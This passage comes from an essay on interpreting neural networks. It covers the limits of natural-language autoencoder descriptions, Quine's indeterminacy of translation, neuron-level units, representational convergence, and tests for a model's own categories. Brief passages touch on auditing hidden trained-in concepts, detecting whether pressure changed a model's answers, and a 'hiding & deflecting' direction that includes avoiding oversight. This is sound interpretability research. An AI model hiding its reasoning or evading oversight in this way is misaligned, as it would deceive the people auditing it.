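The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Sometimes they were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user had never mentioned, because it had copied a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

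This result is compatible with the auditing game. Extra training can leave a model's activations with a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can notice that it is out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so naming it adds little unless the description also links it to the mistake. The test also excluded steering, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict. The test is therefore evidence against reading descriptions as causal explanations, but not against using them to design interventions.

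After discarding predictions that only restated the prompt, Bai found that 60.8% of the remaining predictions in an NLA's descriptions matched the story Qwen2.5-7B went on to write. Some details can be guessed from the prompt, as a storm is a fairly safe guess for a story about a lighthouse keeper. Without a comparison with guesses made from the prompt alone, it is hard to tell how much of the match came from the activations.

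Bazzani and Mossing tested a narrower kind of prediction. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen chose the marked answer, a judge read an NLA's description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the hint had caused the choice. The researchers checked these estimates by removing the hint and asking Qwen again. The judge's scores improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and then stayed flat, and changing the NLA did not raise them. This fits the researchers' suggestion that activations carry little information of this kind.

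Another experiment suggests that the activations sometimes contain information that the verbalizer leaves out. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, put pressure on two models before asking for their opinions, for example by stating what most people had chosen. Simple classifiers could identify from an NLA's text which answer the pressure favoured and which answer the model gave. They did little better than chance at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer, scoring about 0.58 to 0.60 on survey questions. For one of the models, when the pressure was a claim about what most people had chosen, a probe on the same activations scored 0.86, while the text classifier scored 0.58.

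The probe had the advantage of being trained for this exact task, and it may have learned which questions are easy to sway instead of detecting the influence itself. But Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had changed the answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so the reconstruction reward does little to train a verbalizer to report the pressure's effect, even when it could.

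## Do the English words pick out the system's own categories?

Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description can change the poem Claude writes, but that doesn't show that Claude groups animals the way English does. An English word can be right in every case anyone has checked and still cover a different group of things from the system's own category.

Suppose eight objects vary in colour (red or blue), shape (round or square) and size (large or small), and a system gives signal A to every object that is red or round. Each row of the table represents two objects, one large and one small.

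| Objects | System gives A | "Red" predicts A | "Round" predicts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red and square | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blue and round | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blue and square | No | No | No |

"Red" and "round" each predict the signal correctly for six of the eight objects. But if no blue round object ever appears, "red" is correct for all six remaining objects and "round" for only four, so a translator would confidently but wrongly write "red". Belief matching, which compares what a listener would conclude from each message, would produce the same error, and more observations of the same six objects would not correct it.

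There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide eight objects into those that get the signal and those that don't. Each new object the translator observes halves the number, so six objects leave four possibilities. The system might give the signal to both blue round objects, to neither, only to the large one or only to the small one. Observing those two objects would show which is correct. With ten yes-or-no attributes, however, there are 1,024 kinds of object and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them. Nobody can check every kind of input to a real system, so a translator always has to assume that some groupings are more likely than others.

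### Quine's rabbit

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a problem would remain even if a linguist could make every possible observation. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit". Quine's argument that it isn't the only correct one has four premises:

1. The linguist's only evidence is behaviour that anyone could observe, such as when speakers say "gavagai" or agree to it.
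2. Several translations fit that behaviour. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and nobody can point at one without pointing at the others.
3. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate the questions too. Suppose the linguist touches the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour the whole rabbit. But if the speakers' word for "same" really means "part of the same animal as", a "yes" fits rabbit parts equally well.
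4. Nothing beyond the speakers' behaviour makes one of these translations right and the others wrong.

Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that conflicting translations can be equally good, with no fact about which is correct.

This claim is stronger than the one about the missing blue round objects. In that case there is a right answer that one more observation would reveal, but seeing more rabbits would not distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part". A closer parallel among the eight objects is that "red or round" and "anything but blue and square" are true of the same six, so no object could show which description matches how the system works.

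### Three replies

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we could never have good reason to think someone speaks a wholly untranslatable language. To treat sounds as speech, we have to attribute beliefs to the speaker, and we can only do that by assuming the speaker is mostly right, by our standards, about what is going on. We can therefore recognise a difference in concepts only if we agree with the speaker about most things.

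Davidson's argument rules out a total mismatch but allows many partial ones. English has no single word for the system's category, but the phrase "red or round" translates it exactly. The argument also concerns speakers with beliefs. A network could group its inputs in a way that no English sentence of reasonable length describes, and researchers could still measure the grouping by recording what the network does with each input.

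David Lewis replies in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more *natural* than others, in that things that share them really resemble each other. If several meanings fit the way speakers use a word, the word has the most natural one. Rabbits are a more natural kind than rabbit stages, so "gavagai" means "rabbit".

Choosing the more natural meaning can mislead translators. Someone who has seen only six of the objects would choose "red" over "red or round" because red things seem to have more in common, and would be wrong. Lewis could fairly reply that a system's use of a signal includes how it would respond to objects it hasn't been shown, so "red" never fitted. But the translator doesn't have that information, which is why they had to guess which meaning was more natural.

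What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple in English. A basic artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs, as a probe does, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one input is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and the other is 1 for round objects and 0 for square ones. With both weights set to 1, the neuron responds to "red or round" if the threshold is 0.5 and to "red and round" if it is 1.5, so "or" is just as simple for this neuron as "and".

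A single neuron with a threshold can't represent "red or round, but not both." The weights a for red and b for round would each have to exceed the threshold t, so that either property alone activates the neuron, and t would have to be at least 0, so that blue squares don't. But then a + b is greater than 2t, and so greater than t, so red round objects activate the neuron too. A translator who favors natural categories should therefore ask which categories the source system can easily represent.

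The practical reply to Quine is to test each candidate meaning on new cases, as Cordella and Cappelli did with the invented word *zumu*. These tests can eliminate a wrong meaning, but someone still has to think of the right one. *Gumo*, one of two words whose meanings their learner could not find without help, applies to an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles. Like the system's category, it needs an "or", which the learner's list of possible meanings left out. The learner found the meaning of *gumo* in 15 of 30 runs with proposals from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in all 30 when the researchers wrote a list that included "or".

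### What changes when the network is open to inspection

Unlike Quine's linguist, who can only observe speakers and ask them questions, researchers can inspect a network's internals and change them. This access affects Quine's premises in different ways.

Suppose two networks both give signal A to objects that are red or round. One has the units r and o described above and gives A if r + o is more than 0.5. The other has a single unit q, which is 1 for blue squares and 0 for everything else, and gives A unless q is active. The networks agree on all eight objects. But holding r at 0 makes red squares lose the signal in the first network, while holding q at 0 makes blue squares gain it in the second. So "red or round" describes how the first network works, and "anything but a blue square" describes how the second does.

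Quine's premise that behaviour is the only evidence is therefore false for such a network. His premise that several translations fit the evidence is also much weaker here, because an experiment can distinguish between two descriptions that are true of the same objects.

The premise about reinterpreting the questions is harder to dismiss. A unit that is active for rabbits is also active for undetached rabbit parts. A researcher could check whether later layers count a passing rabbit as one thing or as several, but a critic could reinterpret the counting as well. Inspecting a network can't refute the final premise, because Quine held that even the complete physical facts would leave rival translations equally good. However, rivals that no intervention can rule out predict the same result for every intervention, so someone who wants to understand or control the network loses nothing by choosing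 the most convenient one.

Size is a more serious obstacle in practice. Nobody can try every combination of states in a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to decide which parts to treat as its units.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

In the small network with units r and o, each unit is a neuron. The sum r + o is a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons, and it separates objects that are red or round from the rest. But researchers can calculate any combination, including r − o, which this network never uses. So finding a direction that matches an English word doesn't show that the network uses that direction.

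The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns have a similar problem, because they depend on the autoencoder as well as the system being translated. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and nothing in that system shows which version matches its own categories. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders often miss a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods in applications.

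Neurons are better candidates for the network's own units, because the network applies its threshold, or a smoother version of it, to each neuron separately. Many researchers gave up on neurons as units because of cases like a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

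Nick Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

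That neuron's category is much like "red or round". An English reader can see how its parts are connected, but no English word covers them all. Cammarata also found that smaller versions of an image model had coarser categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The 90% figure depends on how jobs are counted, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Someone has to decide that, and English can't settle how the network divides them.

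The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons more formally. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described them in English. A judge given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which rarely contains near misses like the blue round objects. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence because it tests the descriptions on new cases, but it tests only the centre of a category, not its edges.

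Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron was active for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it made the word "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron's category looks like an arbitrary combination of topics, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". Labels based only on inputs, like those GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2, could easily miss such a category.

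Even if single neurons are easy to describe, a whole activation may not be. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token to keep their prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A paragraph of English about one token can therefore mention only a tiny part of what the network is using there. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, which the same researchers plan to test separately.

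### Do separately trained networks share categories?

If very different systems end up with the same categories, we would have reason to expect English words to fit them too, since people learned their categories from the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data or different media, such as pictures and text.

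Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing *nearest neighbours* in different models. Suppose an image model processes 1,001 pictures and a language model processes their captions. Each picture then has ten nearest pictures in the image model, and each caption has ten nearest captions in the language model. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a carrot have captions that are among the ten nearest to the carrot's caption, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of 10/1,000, or 0.01. They found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

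*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some other measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models are unrelated. Activation vectors with more dimensions raise the scores that compare all the distances at once. Deeper models are also more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

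To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture goes with which caption and recalculated the best score many times. If c is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed and s is the real score, the corrected score is

(s − c)/(1 − c)

or 0 if s is below c. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, while the overlap between neighbours remained. The models agreed about which things are close together but not about how close they are.

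Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level for the best pair of layers rises with model size. For a family of LLaMA models, the correction turned a clear positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, such as the last layer of each model, larger language models still matched image models better than smaller ones did after correction. They consider convergence in overall geometry an open question.

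*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that even the agreement about neighbours collapses on larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, since ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 pictures but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000. Models might all place dogs near dogs and still disagree about which ten dogs are most like a given dog. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for a larger shared structure, based on the network of shortest links that connects all the pictures. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that models shared joined a picture to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the earlier finding that models agree about neighbours.

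Similarity can also come from the networks' design rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The random models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score on this measure is poor evidence of shared categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, calls the overall evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging toward.

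Two systems could also match on every distance and still have different categories. Imagine a second system that represents the eight objects exactly as the first one does but gives signal A only to red ones. The two systems would match perfectly on every measure of convergence but classify a quarter of the objects differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection. In philosophy, the *disjunction problem* is to explain why a state represents one thing instead of that thing or something else, and the paper argues that the explanation has to come from how the system uses the state. This seems right, so studies of convergence can make a shared category more plausible but can't establish one.

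### The same relations but different words

Two networks' representations can sometimes be matched up using only the relations they share. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents *vec2vec*, which learns to convert one text model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same text in both. In two of its tests, the converted embedding was closest to the correct one 99% and 95% of the time. Without conversion, the correct embedding came after 4,000th place on average when ranked by closeness.

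This works because real embeddings are arranged irregularly, so there is only one good way to match them up. The eight objects are arranged too regularly for that. Let the distance between two objects be the number of attributes on which they differ. If we swap "red" with "round" and "blue" with "square" throughout, red squares change places with blue round objects and everything else stays where it was. The distances and the list of objects that get the signal don't change. Someone who knew every relation among the objects but had never seen one therefore couldn't tell which attribute was colour. An unknown code with this kind of symmetry would have at least two equally good translations, no matter how much of it anyone recorded.

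In October 2026, Scherbakov and colleagues measured relations and words separately in language models. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side. For each pair, they computed a direction as the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories. They did this for three models from different companies, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

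To compare how the concepts were related, they listed how similar each direction was to the other 1,035 in the same model. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the direction for warmth was very close to the one for empathy (0.943) and fairly close to the one for care (0.850). The median correlation between the models' lists was 0.987, so the three models arranged the concepts in almost the same way.

To compare words, they applied the logit lens to each direction and took the 20 words that the direction made most likely. The overlap score was the number of words two lists shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The average was 0.028, and one shared word gives 1/39, or about 0.026, so the models typically had about one word in common. For instant gratification, Qwen's list included "hurry" and "instantly", while Gemma's included *cepat*, Indonesian for "fast", and the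 programming term "enderror".

Some of this difference comes from word fragments and foreign words, but the score for English words alone was still only 0.055. Chance would give 0.004, so the lists were related, but only weakly. The concepts whose relations matched best across models were no more likely to have matching words.

The 0.987 agreement about relations is less impressive than it looks, because all three models read the same stories about concepts the researchers had chosen. A simple word count was usually enough to identify which side of a pair a story came from, so the stories' vocabulary may account for some of the shared pattern. In a test of ten pairs, replacing the most distinctive words changed eight of the directions very little, which is some evidence against this. A more direct check would be to calculate the same lists of similarities from word counts alone and see how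 much of the agreement remains.

If the result holds up, it suggests that an interpreter could describe a state by its position among other states rather than with one word, for example as close to warmth and empathy and far from cruelty. Such a description would probably vary less between models than a list of the words each state promotes.

### When English has no ready word

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it is a good candidate for having useful categories that people lack names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that separated its chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if it was typical of AlphaZero's games and not of human ones, and if a weaker network played better after learning from positions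 that illustrated it.

The researchers then asked four top grandmasters to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better than before. The grandmasters learned from examples instead of definitions, much as someone could learn to predict signal A by looking at enough of the eight objects without hearing "red or round".

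With only four players, the study can't rule out that they improved through ordinary practice. Better moves also don't prove that a player learned AlphaZero's category rather than one that overlaps with it. Still, the study is good evidence that people can learn a machine's concept without having a word for it.

Another approach is to create a new word where English lacks one. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words for machines' concepts, just as they coin words for new human ones. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), they and Oyvind Tafjord added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using examples of the concept it should stand for. The rest of the model doesn't change, so the new word has to work with the concepts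 the model already has.

Users can then put the new word in a request, for example to get shorter or more flattering answers. The researchers also asked the model to define its new words in English. They tested a definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way, which catches definitions that sound good but don't work.

Some definitions worked even though they would puzzle a human reader. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for very short answers, and asking for a "lack" answer made answers shorter. The researchers call such terms *machine-only synonyms*. Like the private codes an NLA can develop, they are English words that work reliably without their ordinary meaning.

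A new word doesn't necessarily name one of a model's own categories. Researchers chose the examples used to train the words for short answers and flattery, so those words stand for human concepts. To name one of the model's categories, they would have to find a grouping inside the model, as the AlphaZero researchers did, and train a word on examples of it.

### Tests for a category of the source's own

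In the eight-object example, such a test has to distinguish three possibilities that predict different results. The system might respond only to red. It might have one category for everything red or round. Or it might have separate categories for red things and round things that happen to get the same signal.

| Test | Red only | One category, "red or round" | Separate categories, same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
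| Show a blue round object | No signal | Signal A | Signal A |
| Compare the states for a red square and a blue round object | Different | Alike | Different |
| Teach a new response to red squares, then show a blue round object | No response | New response | Probably no response |
| Swap the states for a red square and a blue round object | The signals swap | Nothing changes | The signals stay, but later uses of colour or shape change |

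A blue round object is a *boundary case*, one on which the candidate meanings disagree. Showing it to the system immediately rules out "red", but doesn't establish whether the system has one category or two.

To find the system's own categories, a researcher can measure how similarly it represents the objects. In the network with units r and o, a red square has the state (1, 0), a blue round object (0, 1) and a blue square (0, 0). The squared distance from the red square is 2 to the blue round object but only 1 to the blue square, even though the blue square gets no signal. The network has two categories at this layer. At the next layer, where a neuron responds to r + o, the red square and the blue round object both have the value 1 and the blue square has the value 0, so the network has a single category. A translation should therefore state which layer it describes.

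Teaching a new response tests whether the system uses the grouping for anything else. The training should leave out all round objects and include blue squares as examples that don't get the response. If the response spreads to blue round objects, "red or round" is a grouping the system can easily use. If it doesn't, the category may still exist, because the network could have learned the response from the unit for red. Swapping states is a more direct test. It resembles the steering experiments on Claude, but it includes predictions about when nothing should happen. A swap between two large red squares shows how much disturbance the procedure itself causes.

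The same tests could apply to a real translation. When Scherbakov and colleagues grouped Qwen3-8B's directions by similarity, one group contained denial, cover-ups, corporate secrecy, anonymity and avoiding oversight. They named it "hiding & deflecting", since English has no single word for it. If an interpreter describes a state from this region as "deception", stories about anonymous donors are a boundary case, because an anonymous donor hides something but deceives nobody.

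Researchers could check whether the state is active for stories about the anonymous donor, and whether it is closer to the states for liars than to those for donors who give their names. They could also train the model to add a particular phrase when a character lies, then see whether it adds the phrase for the anonymous donor too. A third test would be to copy the state from a story about a liar into a matching story about the donor. If the model treats liars and the anonymous donor alike in all these tests, "deception" is too narrow a label for the state, and an auditor who relied on it might accuse a model of planning to lie when it was only keeping something private.

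Real results would rarely be as clear as those for the eight objects. The new phrase might appear in 90% of stories about liars, 40% of stories about anonymous donors and 2% of stories about donors who give openly. No single English word would describe that pattern correctly, but a translation could give the best-fitting word and list the cases where it fails.
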